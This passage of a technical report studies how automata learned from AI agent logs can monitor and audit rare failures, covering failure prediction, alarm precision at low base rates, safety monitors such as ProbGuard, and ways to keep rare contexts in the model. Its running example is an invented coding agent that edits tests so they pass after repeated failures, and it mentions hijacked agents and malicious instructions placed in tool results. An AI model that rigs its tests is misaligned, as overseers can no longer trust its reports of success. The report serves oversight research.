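Prediction improves as a run continues, at least for weaker models. On runs by three older Llama 3 models, a predictor built by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had a within-task AUROC of 0.517 after two turns and 0.653 after twenty. On runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50 throughout. Across 17 models in another dataset, failures were generally harder to predict for more capable models. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. This is discouraging for monitoring the best current agents,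 although the models differ in more than capability, and those other differences may contribute to the trend.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested whether stopping bad runs early would save enough computation to solve more tasks. Using logged runs and a fixed budget, they added the automaton monitor to a policy that already chose promising tasks. With the monitor, the policy solved slightly fewer tasks on average, though the difference could be due to chance. A monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 after five turns to help, depending on the budget.

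An auditor can still use a score that identifies risky tasks. If only a few tasks can trigger a rare failure, the score could show where to collect more runs. But it gives little reason to stop a particular run. The scores in these studies also predict whether an agent will fail to do its job, which may have little to do with whether it will cause harm.

### A benchmark with half its runs unsafe

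*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the nine datasets with safety labels. Of its 1,000 generated traces, 503 are safe and 497 are unsafe. A planning program chooses a risk and some tools and writes an outline. The language model Qwen3-235B-A22B then fills in the tool calls, the tool results and the agent's replies. The pipeline makes safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, and in some traces the harm comes several turns after its cause. People checked every trace and corrected five of the safe-or-unsafe labels.

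The scenarios are paired, so safe and unsafe runs have the same tasks, and task difficulty probably can't explain the AUROC of 0.894. But all the traces are synthetic, so the classifier may have learned how this generator writes an unsafe run. Cho and colleagues use only 14 labels for the benchmark, although its traces contain 1,954 different tools. A simpler classifier that used only the label counts had an AUROC of 0.553. Much of the 0.894 may therefore come from features such as message length, which could easily differ when the generator inserts a malicious instruction into a tool result.

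GPT-5.4 read the full traces without training on the benchmark and had an F1 score of 76.7%. Flagging every trace would score 66.4%. A few statistics about each state are probably not better evidence of danger in general than the text itself, so a classifier trained on 800 of these traces probably has some advantage that would not carry over to real logs.

There is some evidence that the synthetic traces are realistic. Li, Luo and colleagues trained a small language model on 2,000 more of them, and its accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. However, that model's input was the text of the traces, and nobody seems to have tested whether the automaton features also transfer to real records.

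Li, Luo and colleagues explain that their benchmark tests whether evaluators can recognise unsafe traces, not how often deployed agents are unsafe. The equal split between safe and unsafe traces suits that purpose, but it makes an alarm look far more reliable than it would be in an audit.

### Alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a good detector catches 80% of failing runs and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. If the scores of both kinds of run follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93, close to the best result in the table above.

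Now suppose one run in 1,000 fails. Among 10,000 runs there are 10 failures, and the detector catches 8 of them. It also raises false alarms on 999 of the 9,990 sound runs. Only 8 of its 1,007 alarms, or about 1 in 126, are for runs that failed.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs fail, the detector catches a share $r$ of them and it raises false alarms on a share $f$ of sound runs, its precision is

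$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The same detector gives very different results as the failure rate changes:

| Share of runs that fail | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 84.3%, as on SWE-agent | 98% |
| 50%, as in ATBench | 89% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.4%, as in the coding agent's runs with a first failure | 3%, or 1 in 32 |
| 0.1% | 0.8%, or 1 in 126 |

Detectors that have been tested also lose precision as failures become rarer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a detector that caught 63% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate. Its precision was about 97% to 99% on test data in which 87% of runs failed. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% failed.

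*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of runs contained an attack, and its precision would be 0.4% if 0.1% did. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless run. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult cases. An auditor therefore needs to know which harmless runs a false-alarm rate was measured on, as well as how high it is.

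Replacing the automaton with a neural network might not help much. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), compact automata reached about 91% of a neural network's score when both used the same events. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common failures are. The paper did not test performance on unseen tasks and agents.

If one run in 1,000 fails, a detector that catches 80% of failures would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% for half of its alarms to be right. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 3,700 sound runs without a false alarm. ATBench has 503 safe runs, and only about a fifth of them were in the test set.

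If only 1 in 126 flagged runs is a failure, the alarm's usefulness depends on how it is used. An alarm that stops the agent automatically would interrupt 125 sound runs for every failing one, and most users would turn it off. But an auditor reading old logs would find one failure in every 126 flagged runs, instead of one in every 1,000 chosen at random. That is about eight times as efficient, although the alarm would miss a fifth of the failures.

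### Warning before a named danger

*ProbGuard*, presented at the software engineering conference ASE in 2026, describes a monitor that predicts danger from the agent's current state. First, experts write predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and decide which combinations are unsafe. Each combination of true and false predicates is one state. The monitor learns a Markov chain over these states from logged runs and computes the probability of staying safe from each one:

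$$P_{\text{safe}}(q)=1-h(q)$$

where $h(q)$ is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $q$. The monitor intervenes when $P_{\text{safe}}$ falls below a threshold $\theta$, so a higher threshold makes it more cautious. For example, if an agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the chain may give it an 86% chance of staying safe. With $\theta=0.9$, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

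Some dangers depend on time, such as failing to stop soon enough after a traffic light turns yellow. *ProbGuard* handles these by adding a countdown to the state. The Markov chain then has separate states for a car when the light has just turned yellow and for one that has almost run out of time to stop.

In the driving experiments, the monitor learned from 30 traces per scenario. The driver was Apollo, a system of neural networks and hand-written rules without a language model. Each of the seven test scenarios led to a collision or a traffic violation, and the monitor gave some warning in all of them:

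| Threshold $\theta$ | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 seconds | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The 38-second warning is of little use because the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive at that threshold. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

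The household experiments used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home, again with 30 traces per task. When the monitor predicted danger, it either stopped the run or added a warning to the prompt and let the agent reconsider:

| Intervention | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
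| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed only about a sixth as many tasks as before. Warning the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Warnings are clearly the better option, at least if the remaining unsafe runs are tolerable.

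Neither experiment tests rare failures. The household agent was unsafe in two runs out of five, so 30 traces would contain about 12 unsafe ones. For a failure that occurs in one run out of 1,000, 30 traces would have only a 3% chance of containing an example. The cost of intervening would also look different. If warnings still lost a fifth of completed tasks, they would cost about 300 tasks for every unsafe run they prevented. (The true cost would probably be lower, since a chain learned from a safer agent should predict danger less often.)

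For the invented coding agent, the monitor can warn of test edits if the chain has a separate state for a third failure in a row. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is then 0.8 in that state and 0.996 after a first failure. With $\theta=0.9$, the monitor raises 20 alarms, all after third failures. Four are correct, and they come before the agent edits the tests. If the learner has merged the two failures, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is about 0.996 after both, and the monitor never raises an alarm. Even with separate states, it would raise none at $\theta=0.7$, so an auditor needs some idea of the risk before choosing a threshold.

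All of this depends on somebody having named test editing as unsafe. Cho and colleagues compared the two approaches without that kind of expert knowledge. They used the most recent label as ProbGuard's state and chose the unsafe states from the labels most associated with failure. The average AUROC over five datasets was 0.641 for ProbGuard and 0.817 for their own features, even though they reported the best of 20 configurations for ProbGuard. The comparison is hardly a fair test of a method designed around expert predicates, but it shows how much the method relies on them. Predicates are probably the better choice for an auditor who already knows which danger to look for. When the danger is unknown, statistical scores are more useful for choosing which logs to read.

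### One automaton for four language models

A single automaton built from the customer-service runs of four language models replayed every model's runs perfectly. This makes monitoring easier, because a developer who changes the language model can keep the same states and probably most of the same arrows.

The failure scores are less portable. Cho and colleagues trained failure predictors on one model's runs and tested them on another's. The mean AUROC fell from 0.877 on the original model to 0.786 on the others. Across models, it was still 0.905 on the telecom data, but only 0.54 for one pair of models on the retail data. All four models attempted the same tasks, so some of the transfer may have come from differences in task difficulty. A developer who changes models should check the predictor again on runs with known outcomes.

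If one diagram fits every AI model, we can't use the diagram alone to distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one. A model that edits the tests half the time after a third failure has the same *edit-tests* arrow as one that has done so only twice.

The difference can still appear in the transition probabilities, provided that the states keep the relevant context. Suppose two models each have 1,000 first failures and rig the tests four times:

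| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Third failures | 20 | 80 |
| Test edits after them | 4 | 4 |
| Probability with one state for all failures | 0.39% | 0.37% |
| Probability with a separate state for third failures | 20% | 5% |

The two models look equally safe if all failures share a single state. Giving each kind of failure its own state shows that model A is four times as likely as model B to cheat when it gets stuck, though it gets stuck less often. On harder tasks, model A would probably cheat much more than model B.

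Such comparisons need enough visits to the rare state. If one model rigged the tests after 4 of 20 third failures and another after none of 20, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time between two models equally likely to rig them. With 10 of 50 against none of 50, that chance falls to about 0.1%. The automaton helps mainly by identifying the situation in which to compare the models. A developer with access to both could then run them repeatedly from that point instead of waiting for more third failures to appear in the logs.

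## What can keep rare failures in the model?

An auditor can try to keep a rare failure in the model in four ways: give the learner outcome labels, require the model to satisfy rules mined from the logs, have a person judge rarely visited states (interactive merging), or collect more runs from the rare situation (active learning). Researchers have used outcome labels and a simple kind of mined rule on AI agents. They have tested rule-guided splitting only on ordinary software, interactive merging only on a toy machine, and active learning only on small neural networks. None of them put a rare failure into the logs and checked whether the model kept it, so this report has to use the invented coding agent as its test case.

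### Outcome labels

If a reviewer has marked every run as safe or unsafe, the simplest way to use these labels is to forbid merging a state that only unsafe runs reach with a state that safe runs reach. Verwer and Hammerschmidt describe a similar precaution from a competition with labelled traces. Their program kept states reached only by negative traces separate from the rest of the automaton, because mixing the two could only make the model worse.

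This rule works on the five short runs in the earlier prefix tree. Only the run in which the agent rigs the tests reaches a third failure, so the rule stops the learner from merging that state with an earlier failure, even as a forced merge. But in the larger logs, 16 of the 20 runs that reach a third failure are safe. The rule allows the merge there because safe runs reach both failure states.

A looser rule could compare states by the share of their runs that are unsafe, which is 0.4% at a first failure and 20% at a third. Forbidding merges between states whose shares differ at least tenfold would keep the context. However, if only one run reaches a state deep in the tree and that run is unsafe, the state's share is 100%, so the learner would also keep the tail of nearly every unsafe run as its own chain of states. Four such chains would be manageable for an auditor, but 400 would be too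 many.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues marked the last step of each run as a success or a failure. Their version of Alergia merges only states with the same label, so a successful ending never merges with a failed one. Earlier states carry no outcome, so the marks don't keep those from successful runs separate from those from failed runs. The marks also recorded whether the agent gained administrator rights, not whether it behaved safely.

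Cho and colleagues tried two other uses of outcome labels. Their discriminative variant compares what successful and failed runs do next from each state, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$D(q)=\sum_a \hat p^+(q,a)\,\ln\frac{\hat p^+(q,a)}{\hat p^-(q,a)}$$

where $\hat p^+$ comes from successful runs and $\hat p^-$ from failed ones. A simple classifier then uses these divergences, together with each state's success rate, to predict failure. If the coding agent's model has one state for all test failures, and a reviewer has marked the four rigged runs as failed, that state has a divergence of about 0.93. This is high: on OSWorld, only 3 of 26 labels exceeded 0.3. The score would therefore direct an auditor to the test failures, but it wouldn't show which failure matters, because the method never splits a state by its history.

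Their other variant uses the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what predicts some outcome. It sorts the labels $A$ into groups $C$ so as to minimise

$$I(C;A)-\beta\,I(C;Y)$$

where $Y$ is the run's outcome and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The first term favours coarse groups and the second favours groups that predict the outcome. A label that occurs four times in 1,000 runs hardly changes either term, so this method could easily put *edit-tests* and *edit-code* in one group, which would hide the rigging completely.

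The table gives each variant's AUROC for predicting failure on new runs, with the gain over its baseline in brackets. The baseline for the discriminative variant used only the length and variety of each trace, and the baseline for the bottleneck variant used only label counts.

| Dataset | Discriminative variant | Information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 0.777 (+0.152) | 0.717 (+0.069) |
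| ATBench | 0.703 (+0.147) | 0.696 (+0.143) |
| τ²-bench telecom | 0.857 (+0.132) | 0.851 (+0.065) |
| τ²-bench retail | 0.660 (+0.064) | 0.637 (+0.039) |
| WebArena | 0.773 (+0.056) | 0.756 (+0.030) |
| OSWorld | 0.778 (+0.008) | 0.761 (+0.001) |
| SWE-smith | 0.702 (+0.006) | 0.704 (+0.005) |
| AgentNet | 0.724 (0.000) | not given |
| SWE-agent | 0.689 (−0.001) | 0.658 (0.000) |

The bottleneck's average gain was 0.044. Neither variant helped much on the two coding datasets. On SWE-agent, successful and failed runs took almost the same next steps from each state, with an average divergence of 0.001. Gains were larger on ATBench, the only dataset with safety labels, but both variants still scored far below the 0.894 that Cho and colleagues got from their main set of features.

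All these methods need someone to find the failure first. If nobody has noticed that the agent rigged its tests in a run, the label is "safe" and the learner treats that run's states like any others.

### Rules mined from the logs

An auditor can instead have a program look for rules that hold in every logged run and require the model to respect them. This needs no outcome labels. In 2011, Beschastnikh, Brun and colleagues, in *Leveraging Existing Instrumentation to Automatically Infer Invariant-Constrained Models*, presented Synoptic, a tool that does this for software logs. It looks for three types of rule about two labels $a$ and $b$:

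- $a$ is always followed by $b$, at some later point in the run.
- $a$ is never followed by $b$.
- $a$ always precedes $b$.

Synoptic starts with one state per label, as in a directly-follows automaton, and splits states instead of merging them. In the paper's example, three customers use an online shop. The initial model has a single check-out state, so it allows a customer to enter a valid coupon, check out and then enter an invalid one. No customer did this, and one of the 27 mined rules is that a valid coupon is never followed by an invalid one.

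The path that breaks the rule is a counterexample. Synoptic follows it as far as some logged run matches, which here is up to the check-out, and splits the check-out state according to which state came before. It repeats this until the model breaks no rule, then merges any states it split unnecessarily. Beschastnikh and colleagues prove that the process always ends, and that the final model satisfies every mined rule and doesn't satisfy any rule of these types that the logs contradict.

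Synoptic preserves rare failures better than Lo and Khoo's filter, which deletes the runs that break a common rule. If a run breaks a rule, Synoptic drops the rule and keeps the run.

For the coding agent, the rule that would keep the context is "at least three failures in a row always precede a test edit". Synoptic can't find it, because its rules only relate one label to another. It would find that *fail* always precedes *edit-tests*, but a test edit after a first failure also satisfies that rule. The directly-follows automaton for the five short runs already satisfies every rule that Synoptic would mine from them, so Synoptic would return it unchanged, with the same chance of a test edit after every failure.

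Users can program their own types of rule, however, and one that counts failures would do the job. The counterexample is then *edit-code, fail, edit-tests, pass*. Every failure comes straight after a code edit, so splitting the failures by the previous state achieves nothing at first. The learner has to begin with the edits and separate those that start a run from those that follow a failure. It can then split the failures by which kind of edit came before them, and do both once more. After these four splits the model has nine states, including one for a third or later failure, and only that state leads to *edit-tests*. (An abstraction function that numbers the failures would give the same result without any splitting.)

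A rule about a rare label is based on few cases. In the example, 20 of the 1,020 failures are third failures, so if the agent were equally likely to edit the tests after any failure, a given test edit would follow a third failure 2% of the time. The probability that all four test edits would do so by chance is about 1 in 7 million. But the method ignores frequencies, so one test edit after a first failure, or one labelling error, would remove the rule and the context with it.

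Splitting states also leaves fewer visits to each one. When Cho and colleagues ran the same failure predictor on Alergia's larger automata, its AUROC on SWE-agent fell from 0.790 to 0.709 in cross-validation, and it did not improve on any of the nine datasets. Splitting will probably make average predictions worse, which an auditor looking for one rare context may accept.

There is some evidence that people can find real bugs with such models. Beschastnikh and colleagues gave a developer a model of a network-measurement system, learned from a log of 900,000 events. Within two minutes, the developer noticed that some runs continued past a step that should have ended them. In a university course, 3 of 18 student groups found bugs with Synoptic. Both tests involved people who had built the system or knew it well, and the study with the developer put some emphasis on finding bugs.

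For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is the method in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026). It learns which states are essential, meaning that every path from the start to a successful end passes through them. The agent in the paper operates a computer through its screen. The method first merges screenshots that show the same situation, using a language model when simple image comparison is inconclusive. A loading screen that appears in only some runs is then optional, while the application's main window is essential. A new run passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right place.

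With a model learned from three successful runs, the method correctly judged all 25 other runs, 14 of which had failed. The agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82% of the time. The sample is small, so a method that catches only 81% of failures would still catch all 14 about 5% of the time. The 11 product bugs also had a single cause, a missing software extension.

This method would miss the coding agent's rigged runs. It allows extra steps between the essential ones, and in the five short runs the only essential steps are *edit-code* and *pass*. A run that also edits the tests still contains both steps. Essential states therefore help an auditor find skipped checks, but not forbidden actions.

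### Leaving thin states for a person to judge

If a state has too few visits for a reliable test, the learner can leave it unmerged and mark it as undecided, so that a person can read the runs behind it. FlexFringe can already do part of this. If the auditor has it print the sinks, its diagrams put dotted outlines around states that the learner may still merge. The coding agent's third failure would then appear as a dotted state with 20 visits, and the auditor could read all 20 logs in an afternoon.

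Another merge could still force the third failure into a common state. FlexFringe also has an option against this. It rejects any merge that would give a new arrow to a state the learner has already accepted. The first failure has no *edit-tests* arrow, so the learner could not merge the third failure into it, even if the third failure has very few visits. Like k-tails, this option gives one logged step as much weight as a thousand, so it also produces many extra states.

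The main drawback is the number of thin states. On SWE-agent, the barely merged tree still had 59,510 states, too many for anyone to read. A more practical diagram would show only the first state of each thin branch, with a count of the runs below it. The developer in the Synoptic study received both the full diagram and a clearer one without 62 of its low-probability arrows, which an auditor could reasonably check by hand.

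To check them, the auditor needs links to the original logs. Synoptic prints the log line numbers next to each state. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues store only the frequent concrete commands behind each label. That suits their purpose of advising another agent, but an auditor mostly needs the rare commands.

A person can also take part in the merging. *Human in the Loop* (Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer, 2017) added an interactive mode to FlexFringe. This mode draws the current model and lists the possible merges, ranked by score. The user can choose a merge, undo the last merge, force or forbid particular merges, or let the program carry out the next few on its own.

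Hammerschmidt and colleagues demonstrated this on 1,000 traces from a small machine whose structure they knew. The automatic version made two merges with a score of zero, which the data neither supported nor contradicted, and returned a wrong model. When the user set a minimum score of 10 and let the program continue, it recovered the correct machine. They recommend letting the program run until the best available score is low and then asking a person. They have not formally measured how much this helps.

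Whether a minimum score protects rare states depends on how the score is calculated. FlexFringe's score for Alergia adds up how far each difference falls below the allowance, and the allowance is larger for states with fewer visits. At α = 0.05, merging the coding agent's first and third failures scores 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 for the *edit-tests* label, while merging two identical states with 1,000 visits each scores only 0.09 per label. Because the bad merge scores higher than a perfect one, a program that flags only low-scoring merges for review would miss it. For an audit, the program should flag any merge in which either state has few visits. Averaging over many automata would also show that a merge is doubtful, but not which logs the auditor should read.

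### Collecting more evidence where it is thin

An auditor with access to the agent can create more visits to a rare state. Active learning does this systematically, by choosing queries that would expose a mistake in the current model. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) extends L*, a classic active learning algorithm, to language models. The learner can check whether the language model could produce a given string, and it can use the language model to generate a continuation from a chosen beginning. If the current automaton forbids a step that the language model allows, one continuation from that step provides a counterexample, which the learner uses to add a state.

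They tested this on small Transformers they had trained on 11 artificial languages, whose correct automata have 2 to 86 states. For four languages of nested brackets, about 100 sampled strings were enough to recover the correct automaton. The result most relevant to an audit comes from imperfectly trained networks. All the strings these networks generated were correct, but the learned automata differed from the correct ones, and the differences led to strings that were absent from the sample and that the networks would wrongly allow.

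Bhattamishra and colleagues counted a symbol as allowed by the network only if it was at least 5% as likely as the most likely symbol. The coding agent's test edits would pass after a third failure, when they are a quarter as likely as code edits, but an action that the agent takes 1% of the time in every situation would not. The method can therefore find failures that are rare because their context is rare, but not failures that are rare in every context. It is also slow for large alphabets, and poorly trained networks can require thousands of states.

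*PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) describes how to learn a probabilistic automaton by querying a neural network for the probability of whole strings. The method allows a merge only if the automaton's probability for every string queried so far stays within 0.0001 of the network's. This limit would protect the coding agent's context. After a first failure, the true probability of the rigged sequence is 0.004, but an automaton that merges the failures gives it a probability of 0.02 × 0.0039, or about 0.00008, which is an error 39 times the limit.

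But the learner has to query that sequence first. Baumgartner and Verwer explored strings systematically only up to a depth of six, then looked for mistakes with 10,000 random strings. If each random string had nine labels from an alphabet of five, there would be about a 0.5% chance that any of them matched the exact nine-step log of the rigged run. On ten networks from a competition, their method produced accurate models with 10 to 91 states, taking between 3 minutes and almost 2 hours.

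Neither method transfers easily to agents. An agent's next step depends on the results of its tools as well as on the language model, and the auditor usually gets one continuation at a time instead of a probability.

Replaying from a known rare context needs far fewer queries. Suppose the auditor restores each of the coding agent's 20 third failures and lets the agent continue ten times from each. The agent edits the tests in 40 of these 200 replays, which together with the original logs makes 44 test edits in 220 continuations. If the auditor simply adds the replays to the logs as new runs, third failures look far too common:

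| | Original logs | Replays added as ordinary runs | Replays reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failures | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Third failures | 20 | 220 | 20 |
| Test edits | 4 | 44 | 4 |
| Chance of a third failure after a first | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Chance of a test edit after a third failure | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Test edits per first failure | 0.4% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

Weighting each run by its natural frequency divided by its frequency in the enlarged logs corrects for the added replays. Each third failure now has eleven continuations, the original and ten replays, so each continuation counts as 1/11 of a run.

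The weights should be used to estimate the model's probabilities, but not in the compatibility test. With a weighted count of 20 visits, Alergia would still merge the two failures at α = 0.05, as it would without the replays. With the real count of 220, its allowance falls from 0.35 to about 0.13, below the difference of 0.20, so it keeps them separate.

If the replays are independent, the 95% interval for the probability of a test edit after a third failure narrows from 6–44% to about 15–26%. The replays don't improve the estimate of how often third failures occur, which still rests on 20 cases in 1,000 and could be from 1.3% to 3.1%. The auditor also needs an environment that can be restored, which is easy for a code repository in a container and much harder for a live website or a real customer.

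If the logs contain no third failures, the auditor has nothing to replay. Tasks with contradictory tests, like those of Zhong and colleagues, would quickly produce repeated failures. But nobody knows how much weight to give these artificial runs, and an agent may behave differently on an impossible task than on a hard one.

Replays from the same moment also share a history, so 220 continuations may contain much less information than 220 separate third failures. The auditor should look at the results for each starting point. If the agent edits the tests in about two of every ten replays from each of the 20 moments, the third failure is probably the right context. If it edits them in every replay from four moments and in none from the other 16, the total is the same, but something else in those four histories triggers the edits, and the model needs a label for it.
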